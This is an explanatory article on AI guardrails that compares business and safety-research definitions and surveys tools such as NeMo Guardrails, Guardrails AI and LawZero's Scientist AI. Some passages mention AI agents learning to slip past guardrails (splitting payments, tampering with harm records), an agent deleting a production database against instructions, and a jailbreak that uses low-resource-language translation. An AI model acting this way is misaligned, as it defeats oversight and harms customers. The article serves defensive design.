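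The simulation also showed that a threshold that seems low can still allow a lot of harm. One guardrail had the unfair advantage of knowing the true probability of harm, but many agents still died when it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10%. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, has about a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A bank that applied the example's threshold of 0.10 to every payment would therefore accept far more fraud than people might expect from that number.

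Another difficulty is that the guardrail learns about harm from records. Suppose the bank records fraud only when a customer reports it. As long as customers report every case, the data fit the theory "harm means fraud" and the theory "harm means reported fraud" equally well. Under the second theory, an agent could avoid "harm" by discouraging customers from reporting fraud. A sufficiently small α keeps both theories under consideration, so the guardrail can reject tampering with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harmful. But a small α also makes the guardrail block harmless payments.

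### Existing language models as guardrails

A full Scientist AI would require a new way of training. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues propose fine-tuning existing language models to estimate the risk of an action and briefly explain the estimate. They also want the model to turn text into separate logical statements, so that it can estimate whether each statement is true. An ordinary language model estimates the probability of a sequence of words, which can be very high for a common falsehood.

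Bengio and colleagues call these adapted models "not perfectly reliable". Models trained on human writing may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation, so the researchers want to train the long-term version from scratch.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails similar to the short-term version, though not LawZero's own design. A language model predicted the consequences of an agent's proposed actions. In one arrangement, the agent could use or ignore the prediction. In the other, the software sent actions predicted to be risky back for revision. The researchers tried four models on digital workflows and household tasks.

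The optional predictions made little consistent difference. On the digital tasks, scores for following safety rules rose for two models and fell for two. Mandatory checks raised all four models' scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but three of the models completed less of their work. On the household tasks, only one model completed a larger share of tasks with confirmed safety when checks were mandatory. Compared with using no predictions, mandatory checks also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on digital tasks and about 3.2 times as many on household tasks.

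The predictions were weakest where they matter most for a guardrail. They became less reliable further into the future, and because most actions were harmless, a model could have good overall accuracy and still miss many risks. Zhao and colleagues also deliberately corrupted some predictions and found that safety could still improve. Some of the benefit may therefore come from interrupting the agent and making it try again, regardless of the prediction. These results are a reason to doubt that current models can already predict well enough for this kind of guardrail, but they do not refute the Scientist AI proposal, which aims at better predictions.

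### The 2026 safety argument and its limits

LawZero has since developed the theory further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which presents a formal argument for the component that makes the predictions, called the Predictor. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x is true". Training would never reward it for what happens after people use its predictions, so it would have no direct incentive to steer events.

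They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get serious harm past the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate the risk in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible Predictors do this, and that training does not directly favour those that do.

The decision rule is different too. The guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining:

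block if ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)) > T

Here p is the predicted probability of harm if the system acts, q is the predicted probability of harm if it abstains, and T is the threshold. The log-odds of p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p).

The comparison matters when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose a thief has a customer's card, and the chance of fraud is 30% if the assistant does nothing and 12% if it freezes the card. The averaging rule with a threshold of 0.10 would block the freeze because 12% exceeds the threshold. The new rule gives about −1.99 − (−0.85), or −1.14. The result is negative because freezing the card reduces the risk, so the guardrail allows the freeze at any threshold of zero or more.

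The proof covers only harm from hidden goals within the Predictor, not misuse by people or errors caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues measure safety against the best estimate that the data allow, so the guardrail could miss a danger that is absent from the data. They set out requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data but provide no finished algorithm.

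Even so, some people already see uses for the Predictor in working systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent trying to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the benefits, harms and uncertainty, and the surrounding software would compare them with set thresholds before allowing the installation. Other, partly independent controls would supplement the Predictor. LawZero's research director, Iulian Serban, calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring and guarding the most advanced AI systems. LawZero's immediate goal is a tool it can attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

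In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge further weaknesses that a better proof would not remove. They require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, because a more capable agent could find ways around it. This could make the guardrail as expensive as the agent. They also say more research is needed on whether the method would work against an agent that hides its goals. A user could also turn Scientist AI itself into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. They propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to guard the first, along with laws and international treaties.

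### Enforcing too little and too much

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) defines guardrails as the part of a system that triggers an intervention when a breach of its safety objectives is imminent. It describes them as a two-way filter between the user and the model. The paper treats monitoring separately because detecting a problem does not reduce the risk unless someone or something acts on it.

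Ziosi and colleagues call missed violations "under-enforcement" and wrongful blocks "over-enforcement". They argue that rapid change makes both more likely, and their list of unsolved problems includes keeping guardrails matched to real risks. For example, the bank's fraud filter might miss a new scam because scammers have changed their wording. If the bank adds a service that advises customers about fraud, the same filter might block people who describe what happened to them.

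Ziosi and colleagues give priority to a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, over some risk-management standards that define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. They therefore leave out measures that only move a risk elsewhere. Insurance against fraud claims, for example, would protect the bank's finances, but its customers would be no less likely to be defrauded.

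The people at risk include users, third parties and the wider public. A customer may lose savings after following a false answer. Someone who has never used the assistant may receive a convincing scam message that it wrote. Bengio and colleagues are most concerned with the public, which could be harmed by AI-assisted weapons or by an agent that people can no longer control.

Some of these harms, such as invented facts and bias, can occur in an ordinary conversation without an attacker. Researchers assume an adversary for the others because people who want a harmful answer will keep trying after the first refusal. Dong and colleagues describe how one group of researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating English requests into languages with little training text. While testing ChatGPT, they noticed that developers had apparently fixed some known weaknesses, but people were still finding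 ways to deceive it.

This assumption affects how researchers design and judge guardrails. Some of the input filters that Chen and colleagues describe look for signs of an attack instead of a harmful topic. They measure perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to a language model, because prompts written to defeat safeguards often contain strange sequences of words. Ordinary customers rarely write such prompts, so testing a filter on ordinary messages would reveal little about whether it works. A high score on a fixed set of attacks also wouldn't show how well the filter works against someone who changes tactics after each failure.

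The adversary may also be the guarded model, even if it intends no harm. If developers repeatedly train an agent to complete tasks while a guardrail blocks some of its actions, training can favour actions that get past the guardrail. The assistant that split the rent into two payments could have learned to do so this way. Bengio and colleagues ask, as an open problem, how developers can ensure that an agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the system that estimates its risk.

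## Where the two definitions agree and where they part

Businesses define guardrails by the company's rules, while safety researchers define them by the harm they should prevent. The two definitions overlap a great deal because company rules forbid much of the harm that worries researchers. The table compares the usual business and research views on six points, though not every author shares them.

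| Point | Business accounts | Safety research accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | The deployer, often with its lawyers | Researchers or model developers, and sometimes nobody |
| Whom the rule protects | The company and its customers | Users, third parties and the public |
| What counts as a violation | Anything that breaks the company's policy, harmful or not | Anything that causes or risks harm, whether or not a policy forbids it |
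| Whether there is an adversary | Sometimes, but ordinary mistakes matter as much | Usually, and it may be the guarded model |
| What evidence shows success | Records of compliance and measures tied to business goals | Error rates on test sets, results of attacks and, rarely, proofs |
| Who answers for a failure | The deployer | Often left open |

McKinsey advises companies to include lawyers in the teams that design guardrails, and to base the guardrails on the actual risks. According to *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), ready-made guardrails follow general safety principles set by model providers, who usually describe them vaguely and give customers no control over them. Yet the customer may have to answer for what its AI system does, as Air Canada did for its chatbot. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) likewise places responsibility for an AI system's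 outcomes on people and organisations, not on the system.

In research, there may be no written rule. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard tests) for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no explicit rules on either, so an agent can fail them by breaking a rule it was never given.

The accounts also differ on who can be harmed. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* that most lists of AI risks concentrate on individuals and populations, but the OECD and the US standards agency NIST also include organisations. Their own list, written at the financial data company Bloomberg, puts violence, illegal weapons and self-harm under "social media headline risk", because such content could damage a firm's reputation.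 A safety researcher would block the same content because it could harm people. This difference matters when choosing a filter's settings. A bank that worried only about headlines might relax the filter on an internal tool that no journalist will see, although the content could harm an employee as easily as a customer.

McKinsey recommends measuring a guardrail's success with metrics based on business goals, standards and regulations, such as offensiveness, bias and fit with brand guidelines. A safety researcher would want to know how many harmful requests got through, and how many more got through once people reworded them to defeat the guardrail.

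### Four answers from the bank's assistant

Suppose the bank adds a fifth rule to its policy, forbidding the assistant to mention competitors' products. The bank can install two guardrails. A policy guardrail enforces only the five rules. A harm guardrail comes from a supplier and covers a list of harms to people, including breaches of privacy and help with deception. The table shows what each would do with four answers if it worked perfectly.

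| The assistant's answer | Breaks the policy? | Harms someone? | Policy guardrail | Harm guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We pay 2.3% on savings, but another bank pays 3.1%." | Yes | No | Flags it | Allows it |
| The balance of another customer's account | Yes | Yes | Flags it | Flags it |
| A letter that falsely tells a customer's partner that their joint savings are gone | No | Yes | Allows it | Flags it |
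| "We pay 2.3% on savings." | No | No | Allows it | Allows it |

The competitor's rate is useful to the customer, who would earn an extra €80 a year on €10,000. The bank may lose a deposit, but nobody is harmed in the sense safety researchers usually mean. Rules like this are common in business. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a carmaker whose chatbot must not mention other manufacturers, and distinguishes such organisation-specific policies from "universal safety", which covers toxicity, violence and hate speech and applies almost wherever a company uses a model.

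Both guardrails forbid disclosing another customer's balance, but they may not be equally able to detect it. Program code can check that the logged-in customer owns the account before it looks up the balance. Hong and colleagues describe the same check for an airline, whose software confirms that a ticket belongs to the user before cancelling it. A guard model that reads only the finished answer has a harder task, because "The balance is €4,310" looks the same whoever owns the account. Without more information, it can only flag every balance or allow them all.

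The letter to the partner shows how a policy can fail to cover a serious harm. The customer wants the partner to believe that they cannot afford to move out. The bank's rule against fraud does not apply, because the bank defines fraud as deception for money and the customer is not trying to obtain any. The bank could add a rule afterwards, but it can only write rules for harms that someone there has thought of. The harm guardrail is similarly limited, since it flags the letter only because the supplier's list includes deception. A list confined to violence, hate and sexual content would miss it.

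Both guardrails should allow the plain answer about the bank's own rate, but guardrails sometimes block harmless answers. Using two can block more of them, because either one can stop an answer. If one wrongly blocks 3% of permitted answers and the other 5%, together they block between 5% and 8%, depending on how often they block the same answers.

The bank would send the letter if it had only the policy guardrail. If it had only the harm guardrail, it would name the competitor's rate and probably give investment advice too. Gehrmann and colleagues measured how much general-purpose harm guardrails can miss in finance. In four exercises, participants tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. Annotators labelled 5,898 of the 10,400 inputs as unsafe under the Bloomberg list, which also covers investment advice and straying off topic. Four general-purpose guard models, used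 as their developers recommended, caught only 7% to 22% of the unsafe inputs.

Many of the misses follow from the definitions, since the guard models had no category for much of what the list forbids. But even on violence and similar content, which they were supposed to cover, they did worse than their developers had reported. The test was harder than ordinary traffic because the participants were trying to cause trouble, and the guard models are now old. Even so, a bank could not have relied on any of them to enforce its own rules.

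A bank that installs both guardrails also has to decide which rule takes priority when two conflict. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes an agent with one policy that forbids sending emails and another that requires alerting an emergency contact if a user is at risk of self-harm. Similarly, if a bank customer wrote that someone was forcing them to make a payment, a strict privacy rule might stop the assistant from telling anyone outside the bank, even though a call to the police could protect the customer.

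### How far the lists overlap

The bank could cover both kinds of rule with one product, either by adding the supplier's harms to its own policy or by asking the supplier to add the rule on competitors. Many companies already combine the two kinds. McKinsey includes both toxic content and brand consistency, and Amazon offers ready-made harm categories alongside denied topics that customers define themselves.

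Researchers have also started testing whether models follow company rules. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) contains invented policies for 30 industries. In its legal example, an assistant for clients must not give legal advice, while one that helps lawyers analyse cases has more freedom to interpret the law. The same paragraph about a contract could therefore violate the first assistant's policy but be good work from the second. Choi and colleagues wrote policies for eight invented organisations, including a bank-like company that bans investment advice, and call their subject "organizational AI safety".

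*Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) goes further and tests several of an organisation's rules in combination. This is closer to the bank's situation, where one question about savings can involve the rules on advice, competitors and privacy at once. It also makes success harder to measure. Even strong annotators struggled to judge whether an answer complied with the combined rules, and the reconstructed chatbots lacked some features of real ones, such as customers' account records.

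Researchers also disagree on where a company rule belongs. Baracaldo's survey of policies for AI applications puts "Don't discuss competitors" under business logic, but lists a filter for competitors' names under cybersecurity, next to one for private information. The second placement makes sense to an engineer because the same kind of software can remove a competitor's name or a customer's address.

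### The refund that needs approval

Hong and colleagues give "refunds above $50 require approval" as an example of a rule that is hard to classify as either a security or a safety requirement. They define a security requirement as a limit on how a system behaves when there is an adversary, and a safety requirement as a limit on the harm a system may cause through accidents or faults.

The refund rule fits both definitions. A swindler might persuade a shop's agent to refund $400 for a parcel that did arrive. The agent might also misread a refund of $40.00 as $4,000 with no swindler involved. The rule would hold both payments for approval. Hong and colleagues conclude that the label depends on the source of risk being considered, "not on how the constraint is written". A shop manager might call the same rule a spending control, and may have applied it to human staff for years. The bank's rule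 on transfers above €1,000 works the same way.

The source of risk still matters when engineers build and test the check. Suppose the bank lets customers approve large transfers by pressing a button. A customer would notice the extra zeros if the assistant had misread an amount, but a thief logged in as the customer could press the button too. Approval by an employee is a better defence against the thief if the employee confirms the customer's identity some other way. Testing with ordinary conversations would likewise show whether the check catches the assistant's mistakes, but not whether it stops a thief. The bank should therefore record which risks it expects each rule to cover, because engineers cannot work this out from the wording alone.

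Hong and colleagues chose to put safety and security requirements in one broad category, which covers rules that prevent a specific undesirable outcome, including a breach of company policy "that could lead to harm". This category includes the refund rule and the bank's rules on fraud, privacy and transfers. It probably also includes the ban on investment advice, because bad advice can cost a customer their savings. Only the rule on competitors clearly falls outside it. The two definitions therefore disagree about relatively little of the bank's policy. They differ on purely commercial rules and on harms the policy doesn't mention, such as the letter to the partner.

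### A wide word or a narrow one

People also disagree about whether "guardrail" should mean only a running mechanism or also the policies and procedures around it. The split doesn't fall neatly between businesses and researchers, and both sides have a reasonable case.

Kandikatla and Radeljić have one of the widest definitions. For them, guardrails are "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries" that apply from when an organisation sets a system's objectives until it retires or replaces the system. These boundaries include filters, as well as decisions about which outcomes are unacceptable and when a person must step in.

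The main argument for a wide meaning is that a running check depends on people. The bank's software can hold a transfer of €1,500, but it protects the customer only if someone has set a sensible limit and trained staff are there to review transfers. If the reviewers approve everything to clear the queue, the money will still reach the swindler even though the software worked as designed. A bank that calls only the software a guardrail may fund it and neglect the reviewers. A wide meaning also gives lawyers, managers and engineers a shared subject, so the engineer who writes the filter is more likely to consult the lawyer who knows the rule on investment advice.

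Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, found that AI researchers, software engineers and governance specialists use words such as "testing" and "assessment" differently, which makes it harder for them to work together. They proposed a separate definition for each term, so that people could share a vocabulary without using one word for everything.

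The argument for a narrow definition starts with companies that have a policy but nothing to enforce it. Baracaldo describes an AI coding agent that deleted a production database, the live data a business depends on, despite clear instructions not to change anything. Those instructions count as a failed guardrail under a wide definition, but under a narrow one the company had no guardrail, which makes it much clearer what the company needs to fix. Baracaldo calls relying on such instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement, since it amounts to asking the model nicely. Instructions can usefully guide a model, but they do not stop an action it has already chosen.

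Choi and colleagues' experiment shows how much difference enforcement can make. They put each invented organisation's policy in the system prompts of seven models, then sent the models requests that the policy plainly forbade. The models' average rates of correct refusal ranged from 13% to 40%. In further tests on five of the models, a stronger instruction to refuse changed the results by little more than two percentage points. A separate filter with the same rules raised correct refusals to about 97%.

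The filter also wrongly blocked many permitted requests that resembled forbidden ones, such as an urgent question about which hospital entrance to use for a colleague with chest pain. The five models handled 80% to 97% of these requests correctly without the filter, but only 35% to 38% with it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow written policies better. The experiment is still good evidence that writing a rule and enforcing it are separate tasks that need separate tests.

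A narrow meaning can mislead people too. A company might install a filter and assume it has dealt with AI risk, even if nobody has decided what the filter should block. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, who work for the vendor Luminos.AI, warn lawyers about this in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*. They define guardrails narrowly, as filters around an AI system, and argue that these filters often miss legal risks that depend on context, such as financial guidance that sounds plausible but is wrong.

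On balance, the narrow meaning is safer. Someone who wrongly assumes that a "guardrail" is software that will stop a forbidden transfer may find out only after the money has gone, whereas someone who wrongly assumes that the word refers only to software can still ask to see the policy. The wide idea also has other names, including "controls" and "governance", while few other common words describe a check that runs with the system and can stop it. Even some sources that define the word widely use a running check as their example. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) defines guardrails as "mechanisms, policies, or constraints", then illustrates them with software that masks personal details before a language model receives them.

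### What people infer from "the system has guardrails"

If a supplier's brochure for the bank's assistant says only that "the system has guardrails", a buyer, a regulator and a researcher could each draw a different false conclusion from it.

The buyer might assume that the guardrails will enforce the bank's rules. If the supplier means a general harm filter, the assistant may recommend a fund even if those rules forbid it. The supplier could prevent this misunderstanding by writing: "The filter covers the six categories of harm listed below. It does not enforce your own policies unless you add them."

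Krantz and Jonker's definition includes policies, so the sentence could be true of a bank that had only a policy document. It could also be true of a bank that had only a filter for swear words, which would not detect whether the assistant gave worse information to one ethnic group than to another. The regulator might nevertheless assume that the bank has its legal risks under control. More useful wording would name the legal duty and the mechanism: "To comply with the rules on investment advice, a guard model checks every answer before the customer receives it and blocks personal recommendations."

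The researcher might assume that someone has tested the system against people who want to cause harm. Suppose the researcher compares assistants with and without guardrails and finds the same number of harmful answers in both groups. If most of the guardrails only kept the assistants on topic and on brand, this result would not show that harm filters don't work, because the study hardly tested them. The supplier should state what the guardrail checks, who tested it and whether the testers tried to get past it.

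Burt and colleagues suggest four questions for governance teams to ask: which risks the guardrails do not cover, how consistent they are, what evidence shows that they work, and what happens when they fail. The comparison of the two definitions adds two more, about who wrote the rules and who answers for a failure. With invented figures, the bank could answer all six in a short statement:

> Program code checks every transfer and holds any above €1,000 to a new recipient until a staff member approves it. The result is always the same for the same amount and list of known recipients. A guard model checks every answer for investment advice, but its result can vary with the wording. The bank wrote both rules, and neither check looks for other kinds of harmful content. In October, testers sent 400 requests designed to obtain investment advice, and the guard model missed 22 of the answers that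 contained it. It also blocked 31 of 1,000 permitted answers. If either check stops working, the assistant makes no transfers and passes conversations to staff. The head of customer services is responsible for both checks.

The buyer would learn from this statement that the assistant needs a separate harm filter. If the 22 missed answers had occurred outside a test, the regulator could ask what happened to the customers involved. The researcher could compare the error rates with those of another system.

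## From a written policy to rules in code

The bank requires a member of staff to approve any transfer above €1,000 to a new recipient. An employee can follow that rule as written, but before a program can enforce it, someone has to decide which data the program compares, when a recipient stops being new, and what happens to the money while the transfer awaits approval. Other rules, such as the ban on helping with fraud, are hard to turn into code at all.

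In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026), an independent researcher, proposes a method for deciding which rules a program should enforce while an agent runs. Koch starts from governance standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which describe how an organisation should manage AI risks but do not define rules that software could execute. A company can therefore satisfy such a standard while its agent has no effective checks.

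### Writing a rule in seven parts

Koch separates four things that people often treat as one:

- A governance objective is what the organisation wants to achieve, such as protecting customers from fraudulent payments.
- A technical control is a mechanism that serves the objective, such as a credential that opens only certain systems.
- A runtime guardrail is a technical control that intervenes during execution. It can allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape an action.
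- Assurance evidence shows which controls exist, whether they ran and what effect they had. Logs and audit records are examples.

A log of every transfer is a technical control and provides evidence, but it isn't a guardrail because it stops nothing.

To turn an objective into a control, Koch writes it as a tuple, an ordered list with seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

The table explains each part using Koch's example of a company whose purchasing agent may order only from approved vendors, and applies the same form to the bank's rule on transfers.

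| Part | Meaning | Approved vendors | Large transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The purchasing agent | The bank's assistant |
| x | The action | Create a purchase order | Make a transfer |
| r | The resource or outside effect | The vendor's record | The customer's money |
| φ | The precondition | The vendor is on the approved list | The amount is at most €1,000, or the recipient is known |
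| δ | The decision | Allow or deny | Allow, or escalate to staff |
| ε | The evidence | A signed record of the decision | The approval, with a name and time |
| o | The accountable owner | The purchasing department | The head of customer services |

An engineer could then write the bank's check in a few lines:

```
if amount > 1000 and recipient not in known_recipients:
    hold the transfer for staff approval
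else:
    make the transfer
```

To fill in the table, the bank has to settle questions that the sentence left open. If a recipient becomes "known" after one payment, a swindler can ask for €1 today and €1,500 tomorrow. The bank might instead require staff to confirm each addition to the list. It also has to decide how to treat a transfer in dollars, because the code compares numbers without checking the currency.

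### The purchasing agent

Koch works through the method for an agent that searches vendor catalogues, compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. The invented company has five requirements for it. Koch rates how well each suits enforcement at run time, using six criteria:

- People must prevent the harm before the action, because a later review would be too late.
- The program has the necessary information before the action.
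- The rule is precise.
- Applying it takes little social or ethical judgment.
- Mistakes are hard to undo.
- The company can record the result clearly and trace it to a control.

| Requirement | Suitability for run time | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders | High | A restricted vendor directory and a check of the vendor's identity before each order |
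| A person must approve purchases above €5,000 | High | A check that holds the order until someone approves it |
| The agent may use only the systems it needs | High to medium | Limited credentials and authorisation of individual tools and actions |
| The ranking of suppliers should be fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Careful design of the ranking, regular audits and human review of exceptions |
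| The company must be able to trace and replay every change the agent makes | Medium to high | Logging during the run, then storage and review |

The approval limit suits code because the program has the amount before the order leaves the company, and checking whether €6,200 is above €5,000 requires no judgment. The approved-vendor rule is just as definite, as long as the company keeps its list up to date.

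Ranking suppliers fairly involves weighing one's lower price against another's reliability, and people may reasonably disagree about the result. Unfairness may also appear only after hundreds of rankings. The company could program a limit on how many orders one supplier receives, but this would check the supplier's share of orders instead of fairness. A coded rule can narrow a broad requirement so much that it misleads people about what the company is enforcing, which Koch calls a problem of "policy fidelity."

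A run-time check also depends on earlier design decisions. An approved-vendor list is easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools. If it could also send ordinary emails, it might agree a purchase with an unapproved vendor without creating the purchase order that the program checks. The limit has a similar gap, since two orders of €3,000 would each pass unless a check on the agent's sequence of actions added them together.

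Koch proposes a design and reports no experiment. The €5,000 limit is illustrative, and Koch relied on public descriptions of the ISO standards instead of analysing them clause by clause. The method gives a company a sensible list of questions, but nobody has yet shown that different teams using it would classify the same rules the same way, or that their agents would make fewer bad purchases.

### Searching for patterns

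Once a company has a precise rule, it can choose among several kinds of code to implement it. The simplest kind searches a message for a pattern and returns any matches, which the surrounding software can mask or flag.

AWS's *Guardrails*, a technical reference, includes a rule that looks for email addresses in a chatbot's answers. The rule uses a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text:

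`[a-zA-Z0-9._%+-]+@[a-zA-Z0-9.-]+\.[a-zA-Z]{2,}`

The pattern requires one or more permitted characters, an @ sign, a domain name, a full stop and at least two letters. It matches "anna.berg@example.com" every time but misses "anna.berg at example dot com", which a customer could still understand. It also matches the bank's own support address, so the bank would need an exception to let customers receive it.

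Patterns work best for information with a standard form, such as card numbers. They are a poor way to enforce the ban on investment advice, as the filter for the phrase "guaranteed return" showed.

### Validators that ask the model to try again

A format validator checks whether a model's output has the required structure. The Guardrails AI toolkit combines such checks with instructions for what to do when one fails. *Enhancing Guardrails for Safe and Secure Healthcare AI* (Gangavarapu, 2024) describes how developers used an XML-based language called RAIL to specify the output. A specification might require JSON, a format that labels each value so that other programs can read it, and a whole number in a particular field.

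Suppose the bank's software needs every mortgage quote to include an interest rate and an expiry date. If the guarded model drafts a quote without the expiry date, the validator returns a failure with an error message. The toolkit then sends the model a new prompt that includes this message. The developer sets how many times the toolkit may retry.

Having the model try again is only one possible response when an output fails a check. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* illustrates the options with a simple word filter checking the model output "damn you!".

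| Response | What the toolkit does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reask | Asks the model for new output and explains the failure | A new answer |
| Fix | Substitutes a corrected value | "you!" |
| Filter | Removes a failing field from structured output | An empty response |
| Refrain | Withholds the output | An empty response |
| No action | Records the failure and passes the text on | "damn you!" |
| Exception | Raises an error that the application must handle | An error |
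| Fix, then reask | Corrects the text, checks it again and asks for new output if it still fails | "you!", if it passes |

The filter accepts the corrected text "you!" because it contains no forbidden word, even though it wouldn't satisfy a customer as an answer. Format checks have the same limitation. They accept a quote with an interest rate of 3.2% when the true rate is 2.3%, because the right field contains a valid number.

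Trying again takes time and prevents streaming, in which an application displays an answer as the model produces it. According to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, only "no action" and "exception" support streaming. The developers recommend exceptions for complicated applications because the application can then respond differently to each kind of failure. The bank might ask the model for a new quote if the date is missing, but hand the conversation to an employee if the answer contains another customer's name.

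Older versions of the toolkit raised an error after a failed validation only if the developer asked for one. Guardrails AI changed this default because new users could not tell whether their validators were working.

Some validators in the toolkit use machine-learning models instead of fixed rules, and one removes sentences that it estimates are made up. A deployer therefore needs to check how each validator works before assuming that it will behave like ordinary code.

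With the current version, 0.11.0, developers now install validators as public packages from PyPI, the main online library of Python software, because the company is retiring its private registry. The company has also stopped hosting the machine-learning models that some validators use, so deployers must run those models themselves or provide their own server. The company's migration guide set the cutoff at 6 August 2026, but AI Engineer's *Guardrails AI*, a company profile checked later that month, gives 25 August.

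In September the legal-AI company Harvey bought Guardrails AI and moved its team to work on Harvey's own agents. Harvey (2026) says the Guardrails AI toolkit is downloaded more than 250,000 times a month but announced no plans for the toolkit's future as open-source software. A company that relies on the toolkit should make sure it can maintain its checks without the original team.

A guardrail toolkit can also introduce risk. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI (0.10.1) on PyPI. NIST's *CVE-2026-45758* warns that anyone who installed it that day may be affected. Deployers should therefore vet guardrail updates as carefully as updates to the system the guardrails protect.

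### Scripted dialogue

NVIDIA's toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, can make a conversation follow a script. Rebedea and colleagues designed it to sit between the user and the LLM and manage the dialogue. Developers write the scripts, called flows, in the language Colang. The bank could write a flow that offers an appointment with an adviser whenever a customer asks for investment advice.

Customers express that request in many ways, so the toolkit first has to work out which flow applies. NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes three stages:

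1. The toolkit reduces the message to a short label for the customer's intent, such as "ask for investment advice". To do this, it finds the five most similar example messages supplied by the developer, puts them in a prompt and has an LLM produce the label.
2. If a flow covers that label, the toolkit follows it. Otherwise an LLM chooses the next step, with the five most relevant flows as examples.
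3. The toolkit produces the reply. It uses a prewritten message if the developer has supplied one, and otherwise has an LLM write the reply, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*.

The script is fixed, but whether it starts usually depends on an LLM. If a customer writes, "Is now a sensible time to get into gold?" and the LLM labels this as a request for market news, the flow on investment advice never runs, and the customer doesn't get the prewritten offer of an appointment. Hong and colleagues classify NeMo Guardrails as a neural guardrail, meaning one that depends on a machine-learning model, because LLMs help run its rules.

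The classification also adds delay. In a tutorial example from NVIDIA, labelling the message "Hello!" took 0.48 seconds and 524 tokens. The toolkit can combine all three stages in a single LLM call, but the labelling still depends on the LLM.

Developers can add exact conditions to a flow, though the inputs to those conditions may be estimates. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the flow runs a fact check after the assistant answers a question about a report. If the accuracy score is below 0.5, the flow removes the answer and tells the user that the answer is unknown. A false answer that scores 0.6 still reaches the user.

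The toolkit's current version is 0.24.1. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24.0 let checks return explicit decisions to allow, block or transform content. It also fixed some bugs that let a check appear to pass when it hadn't worked. The toolkit could treat a check as passed if it could not interpret a safety model's response, and one of the server's functions could return a pass when the requested checks could not run. An operator who looked only at the number of blocked messages might have mistaken these failures for good behaviour by customers. Both cases now produce errors.

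### Conditions on tool calls

A check on a tool call takes in a function's name and its arguments, the details the model has filled in, and returns a verdict without having to interpret a conversation.

NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes basic checks on tool calls in NeMo Guardrails. The software compares each call with a list of permitted tools and a schema that describes the arguments each tool accepts. It blocks a call to `delete_database` if the developer has not listed that tool, and it blocks a weather request that leaves out the city. These checks don't use an LLM, and they fail closed, which means they block calls the software cannot read.

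At the bank, such a check would reject a transfer with no recipient. It would accept €1,500 to a new recipient, because the schema describes the form of a request, not which recipients the customer has paid before. The toolkit also checks that each tool response matches an earlier call, but it does not examine the content for danger, so a command hidden in a payment reference would pass.

A configuration mistake can disable the checks. They run only on an experimental engine that developers have to turn on. If a developer misspells a check's name, the toolkit can fall back to its standard engine, which lacks these checks, and only log a warning. A separate setting makes the software stop with an error instead. The bank should use that setting and send a forbidden tool call after every change to confirm that the software blocks it.

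A precondition check goes further than a schema by consulting the deployer's own data, as the bank's check on large transfers does. It is a symbolic guardrail, meaning explicit program logic that gives the same result whenever its conditions hold. Hong and colleagues distinguish six kinds of symbolic guardrail, illustrated here with an airline's agent.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| API validation | Before cancelling a ticket, check that it belongs to the user |
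| Schema constraint | Reject output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user |
| User confirmation | Have the software, not the model, ask the user to confirm a cancellation |
| Response template | Show a fixed summary after a cancellation instead of one the model has written |
| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the user has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep data about other passengers from reaching the agent |

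API validation, the most common kind in their study, checks a tool call against data and conditions before the call runs. Its guarantee depends on the source of the data. In the airline experiment, the researchers required the agent to include the user's identity in each cancellation call. A manipulated agent could supply the ticket owner's identity instead of the user's. A real airline or bank should take the identity from the login session, which the model cannot alter.

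### How many rules code can enforce

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied whether symbolic guardrails could cover more than a few convenient examples. They first searched agent benchmarks published between January 2022 and March 2026 for rules precise enough to enforce. To find these benchmarks, they used a language model to help remove irrelevant papers, then inspected the remaining 301 by hand and selected 80 benchmarks.

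The researchers found that 85% of the 80 benchmarks have no verifiable requirements, meaning ones that someone could check against the agent's actions. Of these, 49 have no rules at all, and 19 give only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without explaining what is unsafe. Only seven benchmarks have verifiable requirements, and two of those apply them to individual tasks. The researchers could not classify the other five.

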